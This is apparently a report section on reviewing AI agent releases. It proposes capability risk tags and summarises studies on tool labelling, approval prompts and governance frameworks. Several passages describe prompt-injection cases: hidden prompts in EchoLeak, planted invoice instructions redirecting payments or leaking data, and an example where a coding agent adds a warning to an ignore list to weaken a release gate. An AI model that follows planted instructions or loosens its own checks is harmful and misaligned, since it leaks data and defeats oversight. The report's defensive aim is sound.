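A risk tag is useful if different reviewers would apply it to the same capabilities and if it changes what they do next. "Sensitive" is a poor tag because one reviewer might apply it only to medical notes and another to every customer record, and neither would know what to check. "Moves money" is better because reviewers can look for a payment among the tool's effects and, if they find one, ask about the amounts.

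People can disagree about how to apply even a word that seems clear. Yao and colleagues, for example, used a third language model to settle disagreements over which tools were "destructive". A company can test its own tags by asking two reviewers to tag the same changes separately.

The percentage on which they agree can be misleading if a tag is rare. Suppose two reviewers look at 50 changes. Both apply "moves money" to two of them, the first reviewer applies it to one more, and the second applies it to two others. They agree on 47 of the 50 changes, or 94%, but mainly because most changes have nothing to do with money. Of the five changes that either of them tagged, they agree on only two. A kappa score allows for this:

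κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share that chance would produce. The first reviewer used the tag on 6% of changes and the second on 8%, so

pₑ = 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.92 ≈ 0.87

κ ≈ (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With a result like this one, the reviewers should discuss the three disputed changes and reword the test for the tag.

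### Nine tags and their tests

The nine tags below are this report's own synthesis, not a published standard. Each has a yes-or-no question that the reviewer can answer from the inventory entry.

| Tag | Test | Example | Reviewer's question | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves money | Can a call make someone pay, or commit them to paying? | `create_refund` | How much could leave in a day, and who could get it? | Limits per call and per day at the payment provider |
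| Sends or publishes outside | Can it deliver data to anyone outside the company, or to staff who couldn't already read it? | `send_receipt` with any address | What could it send, and to whom? | A fixed list of recipients |
| Deletes or overwrites | Can it remove or replace existing data? | Changing a customer's address | Who keeps the old version, and for how long? | Backups that the agent can't delete |
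| Runs code | Can text that the model writes or fetches run as a program? | `execute_command` | What could any program do from the same position? | A sandbox with no keys and few network addresses |
| Changes access | Can it change who may use something, or which calls need approval? | Assigning an administrator role | Could the agent widen its own access? | A person makes the change |
| Reads private data | Can it return data that is not public? | `read_staff_record` | Whose data is it, and who can talk to the agent? | A credential for only the records the task needs |
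| Takes in outside content | Can the result include text or images from someone outside the company? | `read_forum_post` | What could planted instructions make the agent do? | No private data or outward channel in the same session |
| Delegates or schedules | Can it start another agent, or a job that calls tools later? | A nightly report | What can the job do, and who can stop it? | An expiry date, and approval for each new job |
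| Unknown | Is there too little evidence to answer any of the other tests? | A PDF converter that another company runs | What would it take to find out? | Leave the tool out until someone knows |

A capability can have several tags. The finding about `check_link`, for example, involves outside content, private data and an outward channel. Only the outward channel is new, so the reviewer should mark it as new and list the other two as existing conditions. Reading private data and taking in outside content need tags even though they are not side effects, because they can turn another tool's side effect into data theft.

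The reviewer should apply each test as if every request for human approval will be granted. A payment tool that needs a manager's approval therefore still gets the "moves money" tag. Otherwise the tag would depend on how careful the manager is, and a later release that removed the approval step would seem to add a new payment tool, even though the agent had it all along.

The second test needs an exception, because almost every tool that uses an outside service sends it something. `create_refund` sends a payment number to the payment provider, which already has it. If the company has already approved a service to receive that kind of data, the reviewer can leave the tag off. The exception doesn't cover a new kind of data or a new service.

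"Unknown" marks a missing answer, not an "other" category, and can appear next to tags that the reviewer is sure about. If the answer to every test is no, as with adding a note to an internal record, the capability gets no tag and stays in the detailed list. A company whose agents operate machines should add a tenth tag for physical effects, since none of the nine covers the risk that a call could injure someone.

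### Facts that modify a tag

A tag gives the kind of consequence but not its size. For that, the reviewer records four facts next to it. Here they are for two tools that a release might add:

| Fact | Refund a payment | Email all customers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The company would have to ask the customer to pay again | Nobody can recall the email |
| Maximum amount | The whole payment; no daily limit | No direct payment |
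| People affected | One customer per call | 40,000 customers per call |
| Approval | None | A marketing manager approves each email |

These facts should stay separate from the tag because they can change while the tag stays the same, and because the remedy depends on them. The refund tool needs a daily limit. For the email tool, the reviewer should check that the manager sees the final text and the number of recipients before approving.

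Many companies would instead give each tool a single score of high, medium or low. Suppose a company rates severity, difficulty of undoing the effect, and difficulty of human oversight from 1 to 3 each, and adds up the ratings. A tool that makes small payments nobody can recover might get

1 + 3 + 2 = 6,

while a tool that can take the company's website offline until someone restarts it might get

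3 + 1 + 2 = 6.

The first tool needs a spending limit, and the second needs someone on call who can restart the website. The score doesn't distinguish them, and seven combinations of ratings produce a total of 6. Changes can also cancel out. If a release raises the maximum refund from $50 to $500 and adds an approval step, the total may stay the same, so the approver would not learn of either change.

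Scores also depend on who designed them. Dutta and Moharir compared two methods, which gave the same label to only 46% of agents. But a score does little harm if the approver also sees the tags and the four facts.

### A study of 177,000 MCP tools

Stein labelled tools on a much larger scale, and his results show which labels people can apply consistently. He collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, using data from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as narrow or general. A narrow server works in a limited environment, such as one company's programming interface, while a general server gives access to an open one, such as the web or a whole computer.

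| Label | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for concert tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Think through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow | Any of the three above | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General | Control a computer's mouse | 14.3% | 45.4% |

The action share of 64.8% covers the whole period. The monthly share rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because people installed more tools for controlling browsers and computers. Among servers that registered companies published, it rose from 21% to 71%. The share of general tools grew more slowly, from 41% to 50%, and 94% of downloads of general servers involved action tools.

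"Use" in these figures means downloads from two package registries, not tool calls. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, and he counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Downloads were more concentrated on npm, where thirteen servers accounted for 79.3% of them, so a wrong label on one popular server could shift the totals. The figures are good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but they don't measure what share of an agent's calls change anything.

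To check the labels, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers:

| Label | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Area of work that a tool supports | 74% | 0.57 |
| Payment level | 83% | 0.42 |
| Narrow or general | 72% | 0.3 |

People agreed most on what a tool does and least on how open its environment is, which suggests that tests about concrete effects are safer than tests that require judging breadth. For a shell or a browser, a reviewer can record the outer limits instead of arguing over whether it is "general". The payment labels had the highest percentage agreement but a modest kappa, perhaps because most servers have nothing to do with payments, as in the example of the two reviewers.

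"Action" is too broad to be a risk tag, since it covers refunds, file deletions and phone calls. Stein's labels suit his purpose of tracking the whole field over time. He suggests that future versions distinguish actions by properties such as duration and reversibility.

### Stakes from occupational data

Stein also estimated how much is at stake when an agent uses a tool. The language model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, a database of occupations from the US Department of Labor. Each task belongs to an occupation, and each occupation has a score from 0 to 100 based on workers' survey answers about how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation or finances. Stein treats scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

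Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as administering computer systems. Finance had more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern would predict.

The scores are only a proxy because they describe a person's whole job, not what a particular tool does. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with less serious parts of the work. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. He also considers the absolute scores imprecise and leaves them off his chart. The method would probably match `create_refund` to customer service and give it the same score whether its limit was $5 or $50,000. A government could use such scores to decide which sectors to watch, but a reviewer has the actual limit and should use it.

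### Payment autonomy from 0 to 4

Payments were the subject of a more detailed scale, which Stein developed as part of a trial with UK financial authorities. The model gave each server a level:

| Level | What the server can do | Example | Likely tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments | A file manager | None for payments |
| 1 | Show payment information only | A tool that reads bank balances | Reads private data |
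| 2 | Create a payment request or link, but not carry out the payment | An invoice with a payment link | Moves money, with approval |
| 3 | Carry out payments through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal | `create_refund` | Moves money |
| 4 | Carry out payments directly, with full control | A tool that signs and sends cryptocurrency | Moves money |

The scale separates preparing a payment from making one, a distinction many reviewers would forget to make. But it doesn't record the maximum amount, so a level 3 server might be able to pay out $10 or everything in the account. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether another company processes the payment, and a person might still have to approve it at either level.

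Level 0 also needs care. In the examples that Stein gave the model, Desktop Commander is at level 0 because it is "not payment focused", although an agent with a shell can use any payment key it finds on the computer. Another example, a server with almost no documentation, is at level 0 on the assumption that it has no payment tools. These conventions are reasonable for counting thousands of servers, but a release review should tag the first server "runs code" and the second "unknown".

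The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein's text describes them as able to execute payments, but his chart's caption describes servers with any payment tools, so the count may include some that only prepare a payment or show information. Over the same period, public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold, from 4,888 to 177,000. One figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but payment servers don't seem to have grown much faster than everything else. Still, a developer who wants to let an agent pay for something now has far more ready-made servers to choose from.

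### OWASP's list of agent risks

OWASP (2025), an organisation known for its lists of software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. Companies may ask why they shouldn't just use that list as their tags. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the ten categories, which correspond only roughly to the nine tags:

| OWASP category | Closest tag or check |
|---|---|
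| Agent Goal Hijack | Takes in outside content |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Any tag, depending on the tool |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Changes access; also the scopes of each credential |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | No tag; compare the server's code and version |
| Unexpected Code Execution | Runs code |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | Takes in outside content, if the agent saves it |
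| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Delegates or schedules |
| Cascading Failures | Delegates or schedules; also the number of people affected |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | No tag; check what the person approving a call sees |
| Rogue Agents | No tag; test the model's behaviour |

OWASP's categories mostly describe how something goes wrong, while the tags describe what the agent can do. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines goal hijack as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives. A hijacked agent could issue a refund, delete a file or leak a contract. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. A reviewer would need three tags for it: outside content, private data and sending outside.

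None of the ten category names in OWASP's list refers to money or deletion. If a release adds `create_refund`, a reviewer using the list would probably put it under tool misuse, along with almost every other tool. The list works better as a second check after tagging, when the reviewer can consider whether each category could cause one of the tagged effects.

### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is closer to the tags and modifiers. It treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood and lists factors for each. Impact factors include access to sensitive data, access to external systems, whether the agent can write as well as read, and whether its actions are easy to reverse. Likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy and its exposure to untrusted data.

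The framework's advice on approval also overlaps with the tags. It lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that should need a person's approval. It also suggests letting users set an amount above which purchases need approval. Unlike the tags, its factors describe a whole use of an agent, so a company could assess the support agent once and miss refunds added in a later release.

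One of its case studies shows how a company can turn such factors into rules. Dayos, which makes software agents for business tasks, rated every type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and how feasible it was for a person to oversee each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
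| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem, but act only after an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The tiers are useful because each has a definite consequence for the agent. But Dayos puts password resets and granted access requests in its most permissive tier and changes to permissions in its strictest, though all three can get the tag "changes access" under the test above. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as a low limit on the access that users can request.

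The case study gives a weaker reason, which is that errors in tier 1 cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. The company can reverse a password reset, but it can't take back files that an intruder copied after the reset. The person who requests the action also confirms it, so confirmation offers little protection if that person is the intruder. When recording reversibility, a reviewer should therefore ask what someone could do before the company reverses the change.

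### NIST's work on agent tools

Stein took the perception, reasoning and action labels from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency NIST published in August 2025. It describes a workshop where about 140 experts came up with seven ways to classify tools: by function, access, risk, reliability, modality, ease of monitoring and autonomy. NIST did not choose among them, and some participants suggested combining several.

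NIST also offers a grid that combines the agent's permissions with how far the company can trust its surroundings:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted surroundings | Looking up internal documents | Using one application | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted surroundings | Researching a question online | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

The grid would quickly show that an agent had moved from a company database to the open web. It would not separate `create_refund` from a tool that files internal tickets, since both are constrained writes in trusted surroundings. The tags separate those tools but give less information about the agent as a whole, so a company could reasonably use both the grid and the tags.

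NIST may eventually publish something more specific. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters on agent security wanted the government to offer implementation guidance and promote standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to encourage industry-led standards. The agency has also begun a series of posts on agents' identity, authentication and authorization; the second is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). For now, a company that wants risk tags for individual changes will probably have to maintain its own.

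### A calendar invitation that sends email

The tests are easiest to judge on tools whose names suggest the wrong tag. Suppose a release adds `create_event`, which puts a meeting in a calendar. IMDA uses scheduling as an example of a reversible action, because an agent can easily reschedule a meeting. It contrasts this with sending email to people outside the organisation.

When an agent creates a meeting with a calendar tool that accepts a list of guests, the calendar service may email each guest the meeting's title and description. An agent could put a customer's medical details in the description and invite a stranger. Deleting the meeting may send a second email, but it doesn't remove the first from anyone's inbox.

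The calendar tool therefore gets the tag "sends or publishes outside" if it accepts addresses from outside the company. The reviewer should record the maximum number of guests and the fact that nobody can recall an invitation. If the schema has no guest argument and the calendar is private, the tool gets no tag. "Schedules" doesn't apply in either case, because a meeting isn't a job that calls tools later. A company that only needs internal meetings can restrict guests to its own staff, but the reviewer should still check whether those staff already have access to anything the agent might put in the description.

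### A search that passes on the query

A `search_web` tool changes nothing, and both NIST and Stein would class it as perception. It gets the "takes in outside content" tag because anyone can write a web page. The "sends or publishes outside" tag may also apply, depending on who receives the query and what the query can contain.

If a query could include a customer's name and illness, the tool gets the tag unless the company has already agreed to share that kind of data with the search provider. IMDA warns that an agent can leak data by sending it to another company's API.

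A tool that searches the company's own documents on its own servers would get "reads private data" instead. The difference may not appear in the tools' definitions, since both tools could accept a single `query` argument. If the reviewer can't find out where the query goes, the tool should also get an "unknown" tag. Running web searches through a separate agent with no access to customer data is an effective safeguard, as long as the first agent can't pass it private details.

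### A code push that triggers deployment

Suppose a coding agent can push code, that is, upload its changes to a shared repository. The tool only transfers text, but many companies have software that automatically tests each new change and installs it on the live website.

In that case, text the model wrote runs as a program, so the tool gets the tag "runs code". It also gets "deletes or overwrites" because the new version of the website replaces the old one. The company can usually reinstall the old version, but this won't restore customer records that a faulty new version deleted. Replacing the website affects everyone who uses it.

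The tags here depend more on the repository's settings than on the tool. If a colleague turns on automatic deployment months after the tool is approved, the agent can then change the live website, even though its own code and credentials are the same. The inventory entry should therefore list the branches the agent can push to and what each push triggers. Dayos doesn't let its agent deploy to production at all. A less drastic safeguard is to let the agent push only to a separate branch and require a person to review the code before it reaches the live branch. Tests may still run on the separate branch, so the reviewer should check which keys those tests can use.

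### A payment draft that a person must release

Finally, suppose an agent prepares payments to suppliers, and someone in the finance department has to release each one. On Stein's scale this is closest to level 2, since the agent creates a payment request but doesn't carry it out. A developer might argue that the tool doesn't move money, and that tagging it would make the approver take the tag less seriously on tools that do.

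But under the rule that assumes every approver says yes, the tool gets the tag "moves money", and the reviewer records the finance department's release as the approval. This is the better choice because the agent decides the amount and the account number, and a busy employee may release fifty drafts at once. If an invoice contains planted instructions to use a different account, the person who releases the payment is the only protection.

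Because of the tag, the reviewer checks that protection. The payment screen should show the supplier's name and account number and warn the employee if the account has changed since the last payment. The reviewer should also confirm that the agent has no credential that could release the draft. If a later release lets the agent pay invoices under $200 without a person's approval, that is a new capability for those payments. The tag will stay the same, but the approval entry will change from "every payment" to "payments of $200 or more".

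## Summarising the changes for a reviewer and deciding

The person who approves a release may have only ten minutes and may not be a programmer. A comparison can easily list thirty differences, most of them reworded descriptions. The reviewer has to reduce these to a few statements without omitting anything that would change the decision.

### Roll-up rules

Suppose version 5 of the internal assistant differs from its baseline in 31 places. The developer added `check_link` and, to make it work, opened the network to every web address. The `read_sales` tool now accepts any region instead of one, and its database key has a wider scope to match. A new tool, `convert_pdf`, sends contracts to another company for conversion. The other 26 differences are reworded descriptions and stricter schemas.

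The first rule is to group changes that together enable one effect. `check_link` can't contact a stranger's server without the network rule, so the two belong on one line. If the reviewer listed them separately, an approver might agree to both without considering the combination. Effects that need different decisions stay on separate lines, even if one change causes them all.

Each line then takes the most serious tag of any change in it, and the reviewer never averages. This requires the company to rank its tags. If s(c) is the rank of change c, the rank of a group G is

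s(G) = max { s(c) : c ∈ G }.

The summary line for a group of changes should show the highest risk rank in the group, because harmless changes would lower an average. If a payment tool ranked 9 ships with nine spelling corrections ranked 0, the average is 0.9 but the maximum is still 9. The line should also show the weakest approval requirement in the group, because an agent that can reach the same effect by two routes only needs one of them to be unguarded. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a permission program that follows a similar principle, applying the most restrictive rule when several match a call.

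The maximum risk level can miss a change, since adding a second payment tool doesn't raise it. The summary therefore keeps every tag on the line and separates new tags from wider use of existing ones. A new tag means the agent can cause a kind of consequence it couldn't before, so the company may have no safeguard for it. Wider use can still be the more serious change, for example if a refund limit rises from $50 to $50,000, so the reviewer gives the old and new values.

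The summary lists each unknown on its own line so that none is hidden in a group. The approval monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also keeps unknowns separate. It returns "unknown" when its record of where some data came from is incomplete, and "allowed" only when the record is complete and shows no violation.

Finally, each line links to its differences and their evidence. Every one of the 31 differences must appear either under a line or in a list of changes with no new effect. The reviewer should check that none is missing, which a short program can do.

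### A one-screen summary

For the internal assistant, the result might look like this:

```
RELEASE    Internal assistant, version 5
BASELINE   Version 4, approved 3 March by the head of IT
REVIEWER   A. Novak, who did not write the change

NEW
1. Planted text in a review or forum post could make the
   assistant send contracts, sales figures or staff records
   to any web server.
   Tag        sends or publishes outside
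   Existing   reads private data, takes in outside content
   Approval   none          Undo   impossible
   Evidence   differences 4 and 9
   Decides    head of security

WIDER
2. The assistant can read sales figures for all regions.
   Before     North only    After  all 14 regions
   Tag        reads private data
   Approval   none
   Evidence   differences 11 and 12
   Decides    head of sales

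UNKNOWN
3. Another company receives contracts for conversion. Nobody
   has established how long it keeps them.
   Tags       sends or publishes outside, unknown
   Approval   none          Undo   unknown
   Evidence   difference 17
   Decides    legal department

NO NEW EFFECT   26 differences (list attached)
```

A program can fill in most of this summary from the comparison, but a person should write the numbered sentences. That person should describe the consequences of the changes, relying on the inventory rather than on a tool's description or a coding agent's account of its own work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which a harmless-looking summary misleads the human reviewer.

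Hossain and colleagues tested whether a statement of consequences helps. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and tool are both permitted, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four displays:

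| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. After adjustment, the statement itself reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but this effect is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where the last two groups each approved 7 of 30. The volunteers also judged single actions in invented scenarios, not releases.

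An approver should therefore get both the statement and the underlying facts. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, which is a good reason to prefer an enforced limit to a careful reader. A summary also can't include an effect that nobody detected, and the monitor in the same paper found 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test.

### The four decisions

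The approver decides on each line separately, so one bad line need not hold up the whole release:

- **Approve.** The approval covers one exact version, identified by a fingerprint of its files and settings. If anything changes afterwards, the reviewer repeats the comparison.
- **Approve with a limit.** For line 1, `check_link` could accept only addresses on the company's own website. Software outside the model has to enforce the limit, and the reviewer tests it before the release.
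- **Ask for evidence.** The approver names the question, the person who will answer it and the answer that would be good enough. For line 3, this could be a contract that requires the converter to delete each file within a day. `convert_pdf` stays out of the release until then.
- **Refuse.** The developer removes the change, along with any credential or network access that only this change needed.

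No answer counts as a refusal. Otherwise, a developer could get a change through by submitting it the day before the approver's holiday.

After the release, the inventory with its new limits becomes the baseline. The company should also keep the lines for refused tools, so that the next reviewer can see when one comes back under a different name.

### Who decides

The right approver is whoever would have to deal with the consequence. A company might divide the tags like this:

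| Tag | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Moves money | Head of finance |
| Sends or publishes outside | Whoever is responsible for the data, with the privacy officer for personal data |
| Deletes or overwrites | Owner of the system that holds the data |
| Runs code | Head of security |
| Changes access | Head of security |
| Reads private data | Whoever is responsible for the data |
| Takes in outside content | Head of security |
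| Delegates or schedules | Manager of the team that would have to stop the job |
| Unknown | Whoever would decide if the worst plausible answer were true |

If a line has several new tags, the approver for each tag has to agree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends assigning oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate what they see. The head of finance can judge a daily refund limit but probably not a sandbox setting.

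Authors are not allowed to approve their own changes. They know what they meant the code to do, which makes it hard for them to notice what else it does, and they usually want to ship it. When a coding agent writes the change, the person who gave it the task has the same problem and should also count as an author. A second AI agent can help look for errors, but it can't approve the change, and text that misled the first agent may also mislead the second.

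Authors are also not allowed to loosen the checks their release has to pass. An author who can't approve a payment tool but can edit the list of ignored warnings can still get the tool through. The company should keep the tag tests, exceptions and approval rules where the author's credentials can't change them. If a release includes changes to the checks, the old checks apply to that release, and someone other than the author decides on the new ones.

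In a company with one developer, the approver can be a colleague who doesn't program, because the summary is in plain language. Someone who works alone has no independent approver and should rely more on hard limits, such as a daily maximum at the payment provider.

### ChatGPT's setting for new actions

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes one way to decide in advance. Companies that use ChatGPT can connect apps such as Google Drive, each with a list of actions. For many apps, an administrator can choose what happens when new actions appear later:

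| Setting | What becomes available | What the company still has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Enable all new actions | Every new action | Everything |
| Only enable new read actions | New actions that only read | Private data, planted instructions, and queries that disclose data |
| Disable new actions | Nothing | Changes in the behaviour of existing actions |

The middle setting is riskier than it looks, because a new read action can supply the private data or outside content that, combined with another tool, makes data theft possible. This setting is safest for an app whose data everyone in the workspace may already see. The strictest setting applies only to actions added later, so an administrator who chooses it still has to review the existing actions, which stay on.

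The setting also doesn't control agents that a company builds inside ChatGPT, which have separate controls. The builder decides which actions the agent can use and when it asks the user. A company that wants someone other than the builder to decide has to arrange this itself.

For Microsoft apps, an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, may also have to grant permissions for the whole organisation. This may not be the same person as the ChatGPT administrator. The Entra screen has no separate checkboxes, so the administrator must accept or cancel the whole request. A request can include permissions for "upcoming" actions that are not yet available. The access may then already be in place when those actions are released, which leaves the ChatGPT settings as the main remaining check.

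Blocking actions can also disrupt people's work. In 2026, OpenAI reported that write actions for some workspace connectors had switched off automatically. Pingoru's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026), which copies status notices, dates the first notice to 29 April and the resolution to 5 May, almost six days later. A team that relied on ChatGPT to update its records would have had to update them by hand until someone restored the actions.

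Administrators could turn the write actions back on themselves, but someone in a hurry might enable all of them, including those the company had deliberately left off. A saved baseline shows which ones to restore. OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* describes an earlier fault, in October 2025, when an overly restrictive role removed features from business and education users but also made the ChatGPT Record option available in some workspaces that had disabled it. After any such repair, the reviewer should compare the settings with the baseline again.

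### Agents Shipgate

Three Moons Lab's *Agents Shipgate* describes a free program that reads the files in a proposed code change and gives a verdict on what the change lets an agent do, before the change is accepted. According to the company, the program by default doesn't run the agent, call its tools or contact a network, and the same input always produces the same report.

| Shipgate's verdict | Meaning, according to the company | Closest decision |
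|---|---|---|
| Mergeable | It found nothing to block or review | Approve |
| Human review required | A person has to look at something | Any of the four |
| Insufficient evidence | The files don't support a confident verdict | Ask for evidence |
| Blocked | It found a serious problem that nobody has accepted | Refuse until someone fixes it |
| Unknown | It could not compare the versions | Repair the set-up and run it again |

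The package includes a demonstration in which a coding agent adds a Stripe refund tool, and the expected verdict is "blocked". In a fuller scan of a similar support agent, the program lists two blockers and 16 items for review. Both blockers concern the refund tool, which has no declared approval policy and no evidence that a repeated call won't pay twice. The program lists the lack of a maximum refund amount only as an item for review, so a company that would refuse unlimited refunds needs a stricter rule. The company that makes the program chose these cases, so they show what it is meant to do but don't measure how often it succeeds with other people's code.

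By default, the program runs in an advisory mode, which posts a comment and lets the change proceed even if the verdict is "blocked". To enforce the verdict, the company has to turn it into a rule. One ready-made rule stops only "blocked" changes, so it would let through changes marked "insufficient evidence". Another accepts a change only if the program finds that no human needs to review it.

Three Moons Lab's *Review AI-generated agent PRs by capability, not by line count* similarly separates authors from approvers. A coding agent may make reversible, mechanical repairs, such as adding a missing file path, but a person has to approve broad scopes, approval rules and exceptions. In one example, a coding agent adds the warning about missing approval policies to an ignore list. Shipgate treats this as weakening the gate, a change the agent can't approve.

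The company acknowledges that the program examines only tools that the files declare or that it can find without running code. A declared approval policy also doesn't prove that the host requires approval. *Agents Shipgate* recommends separate security testing, and Three Moons Lab's *Agents Shipgate is the merge verifier for AI-generated agent PRs* says the program does not certify an agent as safe. The program is also new. PyPI's *recent updates for agents-shipgate* (2026) dates version 0.5.0 to 29 April 2026.

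### Asking again in Chrome

Browsers have asked people to approve changes for years. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome disables an extension when an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, and enables it again only if the user accepts. When Flo (2023) asked about this rule in *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team replied that a new permission generally has this effect only if it adds a warning the user hasn't seen before.

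The rule can catch changes that the developer has missed. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, Idrees (2025) complained that Chrome had disabled an extension after an update, and claimed that the update asked for nothing new. Dunk found that the release had gained access to `http://localhost:3000/*`, an address on the user's own computer. The developer conceded they might have added it by mistake.

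Asking for approval again can also drive users away. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock wanted a companion website to be able to open two pop-up windows. The only suitable permission also covered settings for the camera, microphone and location. The extension lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with around 700 uninstalls on an ordinary day, though Maddock suspects that many of them had already stopped using it. He then made the permission optional. Users were better off with the narrower request, which suggests that a gate can improve a release even if the approver would have agreed to the original.

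Still, people often don't read permission warnings. In 2012, *Android Permissions* reported on a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Phones have changed since then, and a professional approver should do better than someone installing an app.

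### How often people approve agent prompts

Current figures for agents are also discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

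The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not why, and their own files weren't at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But other research has also found weaknesses in user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that these weaknesses contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain the effect. A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the command can run anything in the script.

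*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because users may just be approving out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working. It suggests that prompts should show the most important actions and whether the user can recover from them.

Anthropic's change of default should itself go through release review. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans began using the automated check unless the user or company had chosen otherwise. The summary should include each side effect that no longer needs a person's approval, because each is a new capability. An approver could reasonably accept the change on the evidence of the experiment, but it should not go unnoticed in an update.

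### Fewer questions at release time

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and argues that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures give a rough illustration. If the agent asks about every command, a dangerous one always reaches the user, who may catch 5% late in a long session. If a filter passes on only half of the dangerous commands but keeps the list short, the user might catch

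0.5 × 17% = 8.5%.

Both results are poor, but the shorter list does better even though it omits half of the danger.

A release review can shorten the list much further. The company asks the head of finance once whether the agent should issue refunds at all, and up to what amount, instead of asking a user about each refund. Grouping the changed definitions then reduces them to a few questions. This matters because even a rule that ignores harmless schema changes produced hundreds of questions in the study by Ameur and colleagues.

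In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This offers some support for asking reviewers questions that cover more at once. But people also reject plans because they dislike the design, so the difference doesn't measure how much attention they pay to danger.

Yan's experiment is stronger evidence against deciding in advance. In it, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity.

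Most of the failures came from "ask" rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved many of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Neither experiment tested a release review, where the approver sees specific changes rather than setting rules for broad categories. But Yan's result is a reason to be wary of the tempting option of approving a tool on condition that the agent asks permission each time, because that passes the question back to the person least likely to read it. The approver should save this condition for rare actions with serious consequences, and otherwise prefer a limit or a refusal.

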